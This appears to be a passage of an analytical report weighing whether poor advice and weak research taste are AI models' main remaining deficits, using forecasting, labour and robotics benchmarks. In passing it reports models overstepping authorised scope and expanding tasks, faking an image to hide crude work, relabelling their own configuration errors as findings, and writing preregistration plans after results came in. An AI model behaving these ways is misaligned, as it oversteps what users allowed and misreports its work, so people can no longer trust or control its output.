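ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy. In October 2025 the institute reported an average score, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, after adjusting for question difficulty. The model had already overtaken the public. From the trend, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters around late 2026, with a wide margin of error.

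A system from the British company Mantic came eighth out of more than 500 entrants in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament. The rank is impressive, but luck matters in a contest with about 60 questions. Both results predate the models behind the discoveries of 2026, so they may understate what current systems can do.

Even these older results count against the idea that models can't handle open-ended judgement at all. They fit the feedback explanation better, because real events provide thousands of questions on which answers can be scored. Developers don't have to wait for new questions, because they can train a model on events that happened after its training text ends, as long as its search tools don't reveal the answers.

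Advice has no equivalent shortcut, because records of people who paid off their mortgages don't show how they would have done if they had invested the money instead. Forecasting is also easier than innovation in one respect, because the organisers have already chosen the questions and decided how to settle them.

### Which of these gaps could training close?

The feedback explanation has the most direct support. Fine-tuning small models on journals' decisions made them much better at judging research ideas, even though it gave them no physical experience or time for undirected thought. And if models mainly lacked physical experience, it would be hard to explain why they are also weak at choosing research problems in AI, a field that requires little physical intuition.

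Feedback can't be the whole explanation, though. Chess programs can also be scored automatically, but METR found no clear acceleration in their progress, perhaps because people had already made the easy improvements.

If feedback is the main problem, training can close much of the gap in fields with large records of past decisions and their results. Medicine and lending have such records, although researchers would still need randomised trials or careful statistics to measure the effect of the advice. Progress should be slower for rare decisions such as mergers, where each case is different.

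If Zahavy is right, more training on text won't close the gap in physics, but a system with a good simulated world might. A lack of background thinking would mostly be a problem of cost, and it would shrink as computing got cheaper and models got better at judging their own ideas.

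## Are advice and innovation the main deficits left?

Models still fail most freelance projects in which the client has already described what to make and needs no advice or original ideas. That makes it hard to call advice and innovation the largest deficits left. The claim is more plausible in research, where the time people spend choosing problems and judging results limits how fast a project moves.

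### What could "main" mean?

The "main deficit" could mean the largest shortfall from human experts, the weakness that causes the most problems in practice, or the one that limits everything else.

The sizes of different shortfalls are hard to compare because tests use different units. On *TASTE*, the test of research proposals, the best model scored 17 points below the human agreement rate. On a test of paid freelance work, the best model did worse than the professional on 84 per cent of projects.

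A small weakness can also be expensive if it comes up often. Suppose a firm uses a model to process 10,000 invoices a month, and the model makes a mistake on 1 per cent of them. If each mistake costs £50 to fix, the firm loses £60,000 a year. The firm also asks the model about one major decision every five years. If there is a one in five chance that the advice is poor and costs the firm £200,000, the average loss is £8,000 a year. For a hospital or a government, poor advice could easily cost more than routine mistakes.

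A weakness limits everything else when people have to do that part of the work at the old speed. Suppose models do 80 per cent of a ten-week project ten times faster and people do the rest. The models' part shrinks from eight weeks to 0.8, but people still need two weeks, so the whole project takes 2.8 weeks and goes about 3.6 times faster. The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is

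speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

where h is the share of the original work that people keep and s is how many times faster models do the rest.

| Share people keep | Models 10 times faster | Models 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |

If people keep 20 per cent of the work, halving their share helps more than making the models another ten times faster. But the formula is the same whether people spend their share choosing the problem, running a laboratory or checking the models' work. If people in the ten-week project also needed two weeks to check what the models had done, it would take 4.8 weeks and go only about 2.1 times faster. Unreliable work can therefore slow a project as much as a model's poor judgement about what to do. Anthropic's staff,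 for example, now receive code faster than they can review it.

### Why might judgement be the main thing missing?

In the same June 2026 essay, Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but still finds large gaps when Claude has to choose goals, in both engineering and research. It says humans have a "comparative advantage" in research taste and judgement. In economics, a person can have a comparative advantage in a task that someone else does better. For example, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still leave the typing to him. The term alone therefore doesn't imply that people are better than Claude at judging research, but the gaps Anthropic describes do.

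OpenAI divides the work similarly. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort* quotes the company as saying that people still set research priorities and judge results, although its agents do 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour.

A poll of 130 Anthropic research staff gives a rough idea of how much of the work people still do. In March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. If models did their part ten times faster, Amdahl's law would imply that people still did about a sixth of the work. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than fourfold, which would mean that people did more.

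Both companies are describing AI research, and a different weakness could be the main limit in a law firm or on a building site. Anthropic estimates that setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If that is right, poor taste will become the main limit on its research only when models do nearly everything else well.

Anthropic suggests that research taste may improve the way other qualitative skills have, such as explaining why a joke is funny. But it says more computing power and data may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

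Ethan Mollick also finds that the remaining weaknesses are largely matters of judgement. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he writes that the gaps in Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, are no longer simple errors or invented facts. He asked the model to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. It also gave confident explanations of the poems' rhythm and wording that did not take into account what Auden had said about them. Mollick had to point out each problem, and the model then fixed it within minutes.

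Mollick's other trials are less favourable to the claim. When he asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year, Fable screened 22 ideas and proposed a service to tell equipment sales staff about public projects before they went out to bid. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. He did not test whether Fable could run the business, and the plan seemed to assume infrastructure that did not yet exist. These are one expert's impressions, but the model did well at proposing an idea, and the greater doubt was about carrying it out.

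### How reliable are models on longer tasks?

METR measures models by their time horizon. It gives a model tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people different lengths of time, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time, and the 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80 per cent of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task in ten minutes.

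*Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026), a forum post from July, calls reliability the biggest obstacle. It puts Claude Mythos's horizons at about 17 hours for 50 per cent success, three hours for 80 per cent and four minutes for 99 per cent. A curve of the kind METR uses passes through the first two points if

odds of success = (17 ÷ task length in hours)^0.8

| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
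|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 17 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 34% |

The formula also fits the four-minute figure, which I did not use to derive it.

METR's own description of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic quotes, is more cautious. METR put the 50 per cent horizon at "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what its tasks can measure. Even if the 17-hour figure is right, the model would fail about one time in three when given a full day's work, and the user would have to check every result to find the failures.

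A second pass can catch some mistakes. *Current Limitations of LLMs* gives the example of a system that makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time. If a second pass finds 90 per cent of the mistakes, only 1 per cent remain, at about twice the cost. But a model may misread its own work the same way both times, and if the second pass found only half of the mistakes, 5 per cent would remain.

A newer result comes from questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would be right on 91 per cent of single attempts. A user who asked once would usually get a correct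 answer, but would have no easy way to tell when it was wrong.

### Do models stay within their instructions?

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This deficit is serious in practical terms, since it kept a leading model off the market.

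OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi describes it as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He says it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and often expands a task beyond the request. He also reports that most user feedback was negative. This is a review, not a controlled test, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that the company had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with".

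These failures overlap with bad advice, because an adviser also has to work out what a person wants. But overstepping is more dangerous in an agent that acts on its own. A client can ignore bad advice to sell her house, but an agent with access to her accounts might move her money before she can object.

A model can also do less than the user asked. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to preregister a study, which means publicly recording its hypothesis and methods before seeing the results. The model kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results had come in.

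### Can models learn from experience?

Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that models' lack of continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job, was a huge problem. A new employee may be of little use at first but becomes valuable by learning from mistakes and from how the organisation works. Patel compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written notes.

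Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors reached a similar view in *A Definition of AGI*, which divides general intelligence into ten abilities. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent overall but zero for storing long-term memories. They warned that developers can hide this weakness by giving a model more text to read at once.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 can each read about a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). But *Current Limitations of LLMs* notes that models still have trouble combining several facts from a text that long. Systems that summarise or store earlier work can garble information, leave out what matters, or preserve an old assumption that the model then finds hard to question.

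ARC-AGI-3 tests learning over a shorter period. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes it as a test of how efficiently AI agents learn unfamiliar interactive environments. In practice, these are simple video games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored under 10 per cent in July 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up by September. The model scored 99.9 per cent on another set-up, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the text it works from.

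The difference suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was keeping track of what the model had already found out. Trouble with unfamiliar environments therefore seems much less likely to be the main deficit than it did in July. But learning a game doesn't show that a model can get better at a job over six months.

### Can models finish paid work on a computer?

Many jobs require using software designed for people. On OSWorld 2, a test of computer use, Journal du Net lists scores of 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 72.9 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. It gives no human score, so these figures don't show how far the models are behind an office worker.

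Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025) compares models with people on 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and had an average value of $632.60. Each project includes the client's brief, any files needed, and the freelancer's finished work. Human evaluators decide whether the model's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

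*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Part of the increase may come from a better set-up, in which a second agent criticised the work and the first revised it. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of the usual $50.

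The projects exclude physical labour and direct contact with clients, so the test doesn't involve giving advice. Clients also specify what they want in the brief. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5 did much better than earlier models, but the metal prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional. A failure like this has little to do with advice or new ideas.

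Time horizons predict poorly which of these projects models can complete, because models did no worse on the ones that took people longer. Current models can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music, even when a professional could do it quickly.

Models were also poor judges of the finished work. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude. To catch this, the judge would have had to open the 3D model in the right software, which current agents do badly. Weak computer skills can therefore look like poor judgement.

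Results from ordinary office work are similar. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks from their workplace, the research organisation Epoch AI. On average, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the criteria for human work, but a person would still have had to revise or reject their output on every task. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement.

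In one of those tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. In another, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer had made a simple one. Such mistakes support a broad claim that models lack judgement, rather than one limited to advice and innovation, because deciding what to leave out of a chart involves neither.

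Newer models still have the problem. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees.

Even much higher scores would not show that models could do a whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in such tests are well defined and largely self-contained. But a low score can partly reflect the choice of tasks. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built a test from 11 fields, such as chip design, law and biology, and set out to make it hard for the leading models. The best model scores just 12 per cent.

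### How much does physical work matter?

Whether being unable to do physical work counts as a deficit depends on what people expect of a language model. Mollick's definition of AGI covers only intellectual tasks on a computer, and he acknowledges that this excludes most jobs. For an employer who needs a nurse or an electrician, that inability matters far more than any lack of original ideas.

Models are improving here too. On RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 per cent, and Fable 5.1, released two months earlier, scored 27.6 per cent. Anthropic has also published a video of Fable 5.2 controlling real robots. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes the company's description of the robots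 solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap. Examples chosen by a company don't show how often the robots failed, and a simulation leaves out many of the difficulties of a real kitchen or hospital ward.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also says the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch. But designing things can be much faster than testing them. Anthropic's June essay notes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Better ideas for drugs may make a five-year trial more likely to succeed without shortening it.

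### Are poor advice and weak innovation symptoms of other deficits?

Some failures in giving advice come from other deficits, such as poor memory and unreliability. In the simulation of lifetime finances, the model had no record of its earlier advice and failed to rebalance portfolios as markets moved. In another case, a model gave opposite advice to two people with nearly identical symptoms. Fixing these deficits would therefore improve both advice and research.

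| If developers fixed | Advice would improve because the model | Research would improve because the model |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Gave fewer dangerous answers | Ruined fewer experiments |
| Lack of memory | Knew the client's history | Remembered which approaches had failed |
| Overstepping instructions | Left decisions to the client | Kept to the agreed methods |
| Weak computer use | Could check accounts and records | Could use specialist software |

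Other problems would remain, such as sycophancy, which can get worse when a model remembers more about the user. The *TASTE* test didn't require long-term memory, computer use or a week-long project, but even the best model did only modestly better than chance. Poor research taste therefore looks like a separate deficit, although the test was small.

Models' weakness in research taste could still have the same cause as the memory problem. Researchers acquire taste partly by watching their own ideas fail over many years. Models can learn taste from examples, as the small models trained on journal decisions did, but they can't yet keep learning from a few dozen projects of their own, as a doctoral student does. If developers solved continual learning, models might develop research taste, and those that give advice could learn in the same way from what happened to the people they advised.

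### Which side has the better case?

The best argument that advice and innovation are the main deficits left is that the others are shrinking quickly. The best models' scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen about sixfold in the past year or so, and their scores on RoboDojo have more than doubled in two months. Developers can measure progress on such tests and train models to improve on them, but they have few good measures of whether advice helped or an idea was worth pursuing.

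Judgement also takes up a larger share of a project's time as the other work gets faster. If people keep 5 per cent of the work and models do the rest ten times faster, people's work takes about a third of the total time. If models do the rest 100 times faster, people's work takes 84 per cent. On this view, advice and innovation will be among the last deficits to disappear, though they may not be the largest now.

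That is a forecast, and research taste may improve just as quickly. On present evidence, the case against the claim is stronger. On the Remote Labor Index, the best published result still falls below a professional's standard on about five projects in six, and leading models released in November 2026 did not meet an employer's standard on its everyday tasks. Unreliability alone forces people to check work that would otherwise need no human time.

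The claim is also weaker for advice than for innovation. Models already match or beat typical doctors in several comparisons, so any general gap in medical advice is probably between models and the best specialists. Researchers have hardly measured that gap. In research, by contrast, people still choose the direction of the work at the two companies with the most experience of delegating work to models.
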